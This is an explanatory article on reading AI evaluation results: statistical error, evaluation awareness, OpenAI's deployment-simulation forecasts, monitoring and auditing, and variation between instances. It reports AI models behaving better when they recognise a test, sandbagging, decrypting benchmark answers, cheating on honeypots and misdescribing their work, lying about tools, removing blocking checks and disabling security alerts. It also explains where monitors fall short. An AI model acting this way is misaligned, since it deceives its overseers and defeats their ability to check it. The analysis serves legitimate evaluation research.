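Developers can avoid the bias by choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Rerunning the best-scoring setting on the same questions removes the effect of one lucky run, but the setting may still suit those questions unusually well. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network that includes the UK, the US and the EU, tells evaluators to record any changes to their method, the reasons for them, and how the results changed. Readers can use that record to count the settings the developers tried.

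Chance differences are also more likely to appear in a long results table. If two equally good models take 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference significant at the 5% level. A reader who finds a single surprising result among dozens should want to see it repeated.

### What no error bar covers

These calculations account only for chance. They don't cover errors that push every result in the same direction, such as a faulty answer key, a lenient grader, test questions in the training data, or a model that behaves better because it recognises the test. They also don't cover differences between the version tested and the one on sale, or between the test questions and what users ask.

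The honesty test from the system card shows how large such errors can be. The margin of error on its 97% score is about 1.7 points, but correcting for the lenient grader lowered the score by about ten points. Using 4,000 questions with the same grader would shrink the margin to about half a point, but the score would still be about ten points too high.

AISI's bootstrap misses a similar source of error. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. If those estimates are generally too long, all 1,000 recalculations will overstate the length of task that a model can complete.

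## Checking whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested

A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, and adding more questions doesn't remove the resulting error. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. A model may mention in its reasoning that it is being tested, or its awareness may be detectable only in its internal activity.

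cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, adds a second term, *evaluation invariance*, for how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. A highly aware model can still be invariant, and its scores would then remain a fair guide to real use. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude, which allow the model to mention that it suspects a test but advise it to act as if the consequences may be real.

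### How awareness distorts a score

Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share $a_T$ of test cases and a share $a_P$ of production cases. It misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ when it believes this and $m_0$ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

$$\text{test rate} - \text{production rate} = (a_T - a_P)(m_1 - m_0)$$

In an invented example, a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of test cases and 10% of production cases. It misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. It therefore misbehaves in 3.6% of test cases but 9.2% of production cases.

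The error is zero if either bracket is zero. This happens when the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or when suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. Developers who report awareness usually report something close to $a_T$, but readers can't work out the size or direction of the error from that figure alone.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort capability scores. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the test's answers. Counting those answers as correct would overstate how well the model searches.

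A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which the model learns that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment. OpenAI's released o3 model misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of training. A developer relying on such a test could wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

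### Statements in the model's reasoning

The simplest way to measure test awareness is to read what the model writes before it answers and count remarks such as o3's "This looks like a test of alignment". This text also shows what purpose the model assigns to the test, which can matter more than whether it identifies the test.

Such remarks have become more common. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that during o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model made them rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage came before any safety training and included no alignment tests, so the habit arose as a by-product. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark had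 the highest rate of stated awareness that the testing organisation Apollo Research had seen. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any awareness it doesn't put into words. In an OpenAI test that pressures the model to falsify a log, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, while its misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave its reasoning about grading and oversight unstated.

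Graders can also miss remarks that use unfamiliar terms. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and the researchers noticed this only by reading many transcripts by hand.

### Readings of internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for awareness of being tested in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it works. They often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to tell from the activations whether the model is responding to a test or an ordinary request. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) combined probing with *steering*, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern of activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

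A probe can find test awareness that doesn't appear in the model's output. But it may be responding to something that tends to accompany tests, such as tidy prose or made-up company names. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Steering gives better evidence of that, though it may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which most outsiders don't have.

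The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was Anthropic's first to assess alignment with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic used steering to suppress patterns linked to evaluation awareness, then reran scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. According to a second-hand summary by Longterm Wiki, when one such pattern was suppressed, the rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misconduct rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

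If those figures are right, some of the model's perfect record depended on recognising the test. They also suggest that most of its good behaviour did not, since it still behaved well at least 91% of the time. The full effect could be larger, because some awareness remained in some runs. The steering itself could also have caused part of the increase in bad behaviour by damaging the model, which researchers can check by suppressing an unrelated pattern by the same amount.

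Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also describes covert harmful behaviour increasing when awareness of being tested was removed and decreasing when it was added. This matches many people's fear that models behave better in safety tests than elsewhere.

### Changing the cue

Testers can also run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. If they assign the two versions at random, they can attribute any difference in behavior beyond chance to the hint. Outsiders can do this without access to the model's reasoning or weights.

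One such study, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, covered about 32,000 runs of six models. A prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than remarks about testing in the models' reasoning did. But no single added clause had a clear effect after correction for the number of clauses tried.

A hint can tell the model more than that it is being tested. For example, mentioning that graders will look for cheating also works as an instruction not to cheat. If the model already suspects a test, a hint may change its behavior little, and testers could wrongly conclude that it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. To rule this out, they need to check that the model was less suspicious without the hint.

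Unexpected parts of a prompt can also cue a model that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that deleting instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated a model's awareness of being tested, even in capable models. It also found that this awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked.

### OpenAI's comparison of tests and production

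None of these methods measures how far a test result is from behaviour in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study OpenAI published on November 3, measured this directly. It compared results from a safety test of whether an agent respects the warnings it meets during a task with similar decisions in real work. The real cases came from anonymised Codex records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which gives the main figures.

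All six models in the study did worse in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being evaluated appeared in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

The models ignored warnings more often in the test than in real work, so a developer relying on this test alone would have overestimated how often its agents ignore them in real work. The usual fear is that models behave better when they know they are being tested. If awareness simply had that effect, the models should have respected more warnings in the test.

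Hsu and Arnesen's explanation concerns what the models thought the test was for. Attempts in which the model correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% for all attempts. The rate was only 22.8% when the model inferred that the test was about resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The mistake is understandable, because a warning in a file or a tool's output can look like a planted instruction, and an agent that takes it for one will try to ignore it.

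The two groups of attempts might also have differed in other ways. For example, the clearest warnings may have been both easier to obey and easier to recognise as the point of the test. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which they told the agent what the test was for. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one shifted success substantially in opposite directions, so beliefs about the objective affect behaviour. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference.

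That last result is weaker evidence than it seems that the models behave the same whether or not they believe they are being tested. In most test attempts, they already mentioned being evaluated, so the extra statement often gave them no new information. The result doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had believed the task was real.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as tests of its boundaries. A single rate of test awareness that combines both kinds can therefore hide opposite effects.

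Wrong guesses may not explain the whole gap in OpenAI's study. If every attempt had succeeded at the 61.3% rate, overall success would have risen by about 15 points, which is more than the smallest gap but less than half the largest. However, the largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, so wrong guesses may have lowered those models' success by more than the 15-point average.

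Some of the gap could instead come from the matching, which Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge is approximate. Test designers tend to choose difficult situations, such as a warning that blocks the only quick way to finish a task, while many warnings in real work may be easy to obey. Suppose an agent respects 90% of easy warnings and 40% of hard ones, both in testing and in production. If 80% of the warnings in the test are hard but only 20% of those in production are, the agent will score 50% in the test and 80% in production, a 30-point gap that doesn't involve evaluation awareness.

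*A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this problem evaluation-deployment mismatch and notes that it can occur even when a model mistakes a test for real use. In the OpenAI study, the best evidence against such a mismatch would be a comparison of test and production cases that people had rated as equally difficult without knowing which were which.

The study also covers only six models, one kind of decision and one company's programming tool. It shows that awareness of being tested can make a safety score too low, but not that this is typical.

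### Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic reported Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested in more detail than most developers do. An investigator used interpretability tools to review each transcript from the company's automated audits of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence was weak or the awareness wasn't connected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

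cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in size or direction. The 43% can't fill that gap. Suppose auditors found misconduct in 2% of transcripts, both among the 43% and among the rest. If awareness affected only harmless choices, the rate without it would still be 2%. If it prevented misconduct in every other transcript among the 43%, the rate without it would be about 44%. Awareness might also have caused some of the misconduct, as wrong guesses about the objective seem to have done in OpenAI's test.

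cheema also finds it unclear how common awareness was overall. The reported share leaves out transcripts in which the model recognised the test but the investigator found no link to a choice, so total awareness could be well above 43%. Anthropic could answer much of this criticism from data it already has, by reporting the misconduct rate separately for transcripts above and below a score of 6. That comparison would need care, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most tempting.

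*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment using a honeypot task on which Claude models tend to cheat by taking a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

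Fable 5.2 has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, so the experiment suggests that awareness of being tested could hide a lot of misconduct from Anthropic's audits. But peralice had only a couple of days and calls the work very tentative. The post reports the comparison for only one task, and peralice chose the line because it had been the most telling change in earlier experiments, so a typical cue might have less effect.

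The added line also mentions that the benchmark measures behaviour, so it gives the model more information than a plain statement that it is being evaluated, and may come close to naming the objective. This could help explain why the line had such a large effect when OpenAI's plain statement had none. A model that recognises a honeypot can usually tell what behaviour the testers want, whereas OpenAI's models often misread the purpose of the warnings test.

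peralice's other results also suggest that Fable 5.2 behaves best where the trap is easiest to spot. On an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, it cheated in about 10% of runs on average and almost never in most environments, while Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%. It did cheat on a programming task from TerminalBench 4.0 that was not built as a honeypot but had flaws a model could exploit. In some honeypot runs, the model had also misdescribed its own solution so convincingly that peralice at first took correct reports of cheating for grader errors. One ordinary task isn't enough to establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to treat the 10% as the model's cheating rate in ordinary work.

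### What a good score supports when awareness is high

High awareness of being tested is becoming normal among the most capable models. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report of more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He expects future versions to always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes its approach.

A good safety score from such a model shows that it can work out what the testers want and do it, so the score is closer to a capability result than a propensity result. If the furniture shop's manager reads that a model almost never invented delivery dates but recognised the test in most cases, the manager can conclude that the model can admit that a record is blank, but can't tell whether it will do so for an impatient customer.

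Evaluation awareness weakens developers' claims about hidden goals more than any others, because a model hiding such goals would have good reason to pass a test it recognised. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR rated its agreement with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not be hiding misaligned goals as "Uncertain". METR's main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness, since honeypots are less informative when the model can tell they are artificial.

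A test's ranking of models can be more reliable than the rates it measures. OpenAI notes that models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in production, even though the test underestimated all of them. The size of the difference between models is less reliable. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 with or without the extra line, but adding the line widened the gap from 23 points to 46.

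A good score isn't trustworthy just because the model rarely says it is being tested, since it may have stopped mentioning its suspicions. The most reassuring result would be for the model to behave the same way when its beliefs about the test change. Testers could run each scenario with obvious signs of a test, with those signs removed, and with a misleading hint about the objective. They would also need evidence from probes or the model's reasoning that these changes affected what it believed, because it might have suspected a test in every version.

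Such a comparison takes many runs. If a model misbehaves in about 5% of runs of each version, testers need about 900 runs of each, spread over many distinct scenarios, to estimate the difference to within 2 percentage points. With 100 runs of each, the margin is about 6 points, so the misbehavior rate could more than double without testers detecting it.

If behaviour changes with the cue, the developer can report the rates from both versions and base its safety claim on the worse one. It can also try to build tests that models can't distinguish from real use. ivanov, who designs such tests, argues that it would then be acceptable for models to suspect tests during real work too, because they would behave the same way in both settings. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one approach, deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model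 responds to real past conversations. Inconsistent replies from simulated tools can still reveal the test. An environment that seemed real to one model may also look artificial to its successor, so the developer has to repeat these checks for each new model.

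## Comparing test results with behaviour in real use

A safety test score usually doesn't predict how often something will go wrong in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains two figures for harassment, meaning abusive or threatening content aimed at a person or group. On a set of deliberately hard prompts, 17.8% of the model's replies broke OpenAI's rules. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI expected about 0.056% of replies to break them before any other safeguards took effect. The first figure is about 300 times the second because OpenAI built the hard set around conversations that its existing models handled badly.

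The lower figure comes from deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real past messages. After release, a developer can check how well the simulation's forecast matched real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published such a check for OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026).

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

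1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model answers the message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for each grader. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for real use.
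5. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

To do this, the furniture shop would take last month's emails about late sofas, remove the old model's replies, and have the new model write its own.

Real conversations also contain few signs of a test. When GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests in every group.

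### How OpenAI tested its forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure for GPT-5.4, from disallowed sexual content to lying about what a tool returned. They also reconstructed the forecasts the method would have given for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

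They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other starts from the hard prompts that OpenAI already uses in its system cards, which cover only nine of the 20 categories. To turn a failure rate $x$ on the hard prompts into a production rate $q$, the researchers fitted

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

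to the three earlier models, separately for each category.

The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose their claims after seeing the results. They expected the simulation to beat both the assumption of no change and the hard prompts. They also expected no new kind of misaligned behaviour to occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies.

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI therefore did not have these final forecasts when it decided to release the model. The team later found two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had favoured the simulation, and corrected them in the published results.

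### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the hard prompts on 27 changes across nine categories and three releases. In 13 of the 27, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and the hard prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%).

Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model had ever failed a hard prompt on that topic, so the test could not register a change in either direction. This weakness affects only that topic. Without it, the simulation is correct in 9 out of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10.

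The 92% also covers only changes that turned out to be large, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. A developer would rather know how far to trust a forecast of a large change, which can be roughly worked out from the published rates. The simulation forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in about 12 cases and got the direction right in about 10 of them.

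The forecasts were also tested on the size of each rate. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, much of that correlation arises because the same failures are common from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

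The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
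| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best at predicting the rate of lying about tools, which more than tripled, an increase that a forecast of no change would have missed. The hard prompts were an especially poor guide to non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to those prompts, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

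### What the forecasts got wrong

The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

To compare whole sets of forecasts, the researchers used a score that rises as the real outcome becomes more surprising. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the graders flag $K$ of $N$ real replies, the score is

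$$-\bigl(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr)$$

Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change ($p \approx 0.66$), so the first hypothesis got no support. The simulation did better in 11 categories and worse in nine.

This score gives common failures a lot of weight. The simulation's estimate for fabricated facts was off by a factor of 2.5, which worsened its score more than being off by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking. A developer that cares most about a rare but serious failure should therefore look at the error for that category rather than the average.

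The simulation beat the hard prompts in six of nine categories ($p \approx 0.047$). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation of their second hypothesis, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before release did not beat the hard prompts by a statistically significant margin ($p \approx 0.13$).

OpenAI puts the median error across its forecasts at a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors about ten times bigger. If the forecast for some failure is 10 per 100,000, the real rate will often be between 7 and 15, but it could be over 100. That is accurate enough to decide which failures to investigate first, but not to clear a model for release when the forecast is 2 per 100,000 and a rate of 35 would block the release.

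### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can fail because users start asking for different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. The researchers separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 in the simulator a second time, on conversations from its own release. Let $r_{\text{forecast}}$ be its failure rate on the old GPT-5.2 conversations, $r_{\text{replay}}$ its simulated rate on the newer ones, and $r_{\text{real}}$ its rate in production. Then

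$$\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{real}}} = \frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{replay}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{replay}}}{r_{\text{real}}}$$

The first ratio on the right shows the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and simulator stay the same. The second shows the effect of the simulator. These effects can partly cancel, so a forecast may look good despite two errors in opposite directions.

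The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulator alone accounted for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from the real product's, which they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should have fewer extreme errors, but confirming this will require another round of scoring after release.

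Failure rates also varied while the model stayed the same, and in a typical category they varied more within one model's release period than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers recommend sampling from the most recent weeks, since those conversations should be more like the ones the new model will have.

### What the simulation leaves out

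The main study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It excludes traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, OpenAI's own staff and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excludes temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The furniture shop's assistant runs through an API, so the forecasts include no conversations like its own. The rate is also an average, so it can hide large differences between instances.

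The simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies come from the old model, and the user never responds to the new reply. The simulation could therefore miss a model that gradually encourages a lonely user to depend on it, because that model might do little wrong in a single reply to a conversation the old model conducted. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, though a fault in the simulator could also explain that. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

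The method also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The search for new kinds of failure has a similar limit. The 0.003% in the third hypothesis corresponds to about 20 cases in 700,000 replies, and the calculation assumes that the audit detects any kind of failure that appears at least ten times. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The simulation's audit, applied in hindsight to GPT-5.1, would have caught calculator hacking before release, but one fairly common failure is not much evidence of how many others the audit would detect.

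The graders are the same before and after release, so the two rates are comparable, but both could still be wrong. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both samples, the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. An unreleased model that could delete real files or send real messages might cause the harm the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

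The second model was given the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of earlier tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change them. To measure realism, the researchers gave a third model one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A perfect simulation would reach 50%. But all three models were from OpenAI, and the researchers had tuned the second model's prompts against this judge, so a different judge might still spot the difference.

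OpenAI used the method before it released GPT-5.5. In simulated coding work, the model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, for example by acting when the user had only asked a question. Serious failures occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models. OpenAI treats these results as evidence only about internal use, because its staff do different work from its customers.

### Forecasting from public conversations

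Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can run the same method on public ones. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to have published in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models answer 100,000 of them. Predictions from these answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. When predicting which of two models would do better in a category, the researchers were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

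In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five models. Using WildChat, they found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the old conversations contained no trace of it. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, as outsiders usually have to, raised the average error on misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader often needs the reasoning to see that the model had doubts.

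WildChat works much less well for failures that arise when models use tools or carry out long tasks. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also had an OpenAI model judge 15 models from four companies on WildChat prompts. For the 11 models with results from both methods, the ranking almost exactly matched that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for severe misconduct in invented scenarios. One explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that everyday faults such as made-up facts may drive Petri's overall scores too. A regulator shouldn't take a good WildChat ranking as evidence about severe misconduct until someone has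 distinguished between the two explanations.

### Fixed tests, monitoring and auditing

Forecasts like these are one of several ways to learn about a model's behaviour. In a post of December 3, 2026, OpenAI describes its three main approaches. Fixed tests give every model the same tasks. Production monitoring looks for failures in real work, including work by OpenAI's own staff. In adversarial auditing, other AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. The table also includes deployment simulation, which OpenAI presents as a way to compare models on the same real conversations.

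| Evidence | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether a known failure has become more or less common from one model to the next | How often the failure occurs in real use; failures that nobody has thought of |
| Production monitoring | How often detectable failures occur with current users, tasks and safeguards | What the model would do without the safeguards; whether a change comes from the model or its users |
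| Adversarial auditing | Whether a failure is possible, what brings it about, and whether safeguards catch it | How often it happens when nobody is looking for it |
| Deployment simulation | Roughly how often fairly common failures will occur after release | Very rare failures; uses that don't exist yet |

Suppose an agent uses someone else's password in 6% of the tasks in a fixed test. Monitoring finds it doing the same in 2 of every 100,000 real sessions, and an auditor gets it to do so in one out of three attempts after a day of adjusting the task. These invented figures don't contradict one another. The 6% is useful for comparing the agent with its successor, and the 2 in 100,000 is useful for estimating how many incidents to expect. The auditor's result matters most if attackers will also have a day to adjust the task.

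An auditor can find failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use. OpenAI's auditors have found models removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. A long search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a more skilled auditor might have found something.

Monitoring can catch failures that testers didn't anticipate. In one case, an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. But someone has to notice the failure, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 shows how staff could miss one. The company's monitor rates misconduct from 0 to 4, and staff mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated 3, the monitor gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of trials. To test the monitor on unfamiliar misconduct, OpenAI removed the relevant category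 from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of serious cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Staff might never have read the cases rated below 3, although OpenAI was working on ways to bring unusual lower-rated cases to their attention.

### A model card with results from real use

Few reports include any results from production. An exception is the card OpenAI (2026) published on November 16 for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has separate sections on offline evaluation, online evaluation and testing by partners. The classifier is much narrower than a chatbot, but its card shows what each kind of result adds.

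In tests on images from production, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts as previously unknown abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the new classifier could cut the number of images for review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as OpenAI's existing system, and that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. These two figures are consistent, since finding the same number of abusive images while flagging 48% fewer makes each flagged image about 1.9 times as likely to be abusive.

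The share of correct alerts, called *precision*, depends on how common the material is as well as on the classifier. Let $\pi$ be the share of images that are abusive, $t$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If the classifier flags 85% of abusive images and 0.1% of other images, its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is about 90% when one image in 100 is abusive and about 46% when one in 1,000 is. Another company that adopts the classifier therefore can't assume that 72% of its own alerts will be correct.

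Precision also doesn't measure how many abusive images the classifier missed. To measure that, OpenAI needed images whose content was already known, and it got them from past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble those in real use, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

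## Why instances with identical weights behave differently

A failure rate from a test, a simulation or production is an average over many instances. If the furniture shop's assistant invents a delivery date in 3% of its replies, every instance might do so 3% of the time, or three instances in 100 might do so every time. Both are possible with a single set of weights, because the weights alone don't determine what a model does.

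Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, build this into their notation. A language model gives every token it could write next a score, called a *logit*, and the software converts the logits into probabilities. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $x$ the text so far, $K$ the program that runs the model, $z$ the logits and $T$ the temperature. The probability that the next token is $v$ is then

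$$\pi_\theta^K(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp\bigl(z_\theta^K(x)_v / T\bigr)}{\sum_u \exp\bigl(z_\theta^K(x)_u / T\bigr)}$$

These probabilities depend on the text and the program as well as the weights. The text includes the system prompt, the conversation, tool results and any notes from earlier sessions, and two instances rarely share all of that for long.

Some differences between instances are *noise*, meaning they may disappear or reverse when testers rerun both instances from the same starting point. Other differences are lasting and reappear in every rerun. Running a model more times averages out the noise but not the lasting differences, so a customer whose instance behaves worse because of a lasting difference gets that behaviour every day.

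### Random sampling

The software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose the assistant has a 3% chance of inventing a date in reply to one particular email. If two identical instances receive this email, there is about a 6% chance that one will invent a date and the other won't. The instance that invents a date today is no more likely than the other to invent one tomorrow.

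Each token the model writes becomes part of the text that determines the next one, so small differences can grow, as they did in the coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared. Once the assistant has written "Your sofa will arrive on", it is very likely to give a date. A chance event can therefore affect the rest of a conversation, and other conversations too if the assistant saves notes for later.

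### Rounding and batching

Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, because computers round as they add. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 101. A language model performs billions of additions, and their order can depend on the software, the chip and the *batch*, meaning the group of requests a server processes together.

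The resulting changes in the logits are usually small, so they matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. Let $\gamma(x)$ be the gap between the two highest logits and $\varepsilon_v$ the change in the logit of token $v$. Wu and Xu prove that the top token stays the same whenever

$$\max_v \varepsilon_v - \min_u \varepsilon_u < \gamma(x)$$

The left side is the most that any token can gain on any other. If that is less than the top token's lead, no other token can overtake it.

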